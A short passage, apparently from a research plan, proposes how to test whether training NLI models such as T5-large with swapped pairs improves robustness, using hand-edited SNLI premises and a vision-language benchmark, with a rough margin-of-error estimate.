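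Each test should use the same trained model and settings, since retraining hid the downside in visual question answering. For image models, the benchmark from *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* is a good addition. It has four phrasings per image, one of them written from the image alone, and comparing them makes it easier to tell whether errors come from the image or the wording.

The hand-edited premises are the best first test because a topic check gives no advantage on them. A researcher could fine-tune T5-large on MNLI with and without swapped pairs, then test both versions on Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 edited SNLI examples. The new label is entailment or contradiction in 200 of them, so answering "neutral" is wrong there. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 15% of those 200, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 5 points, which is small enough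 to detect a gain anywhere near the 28 points T5-large gained on CAT.
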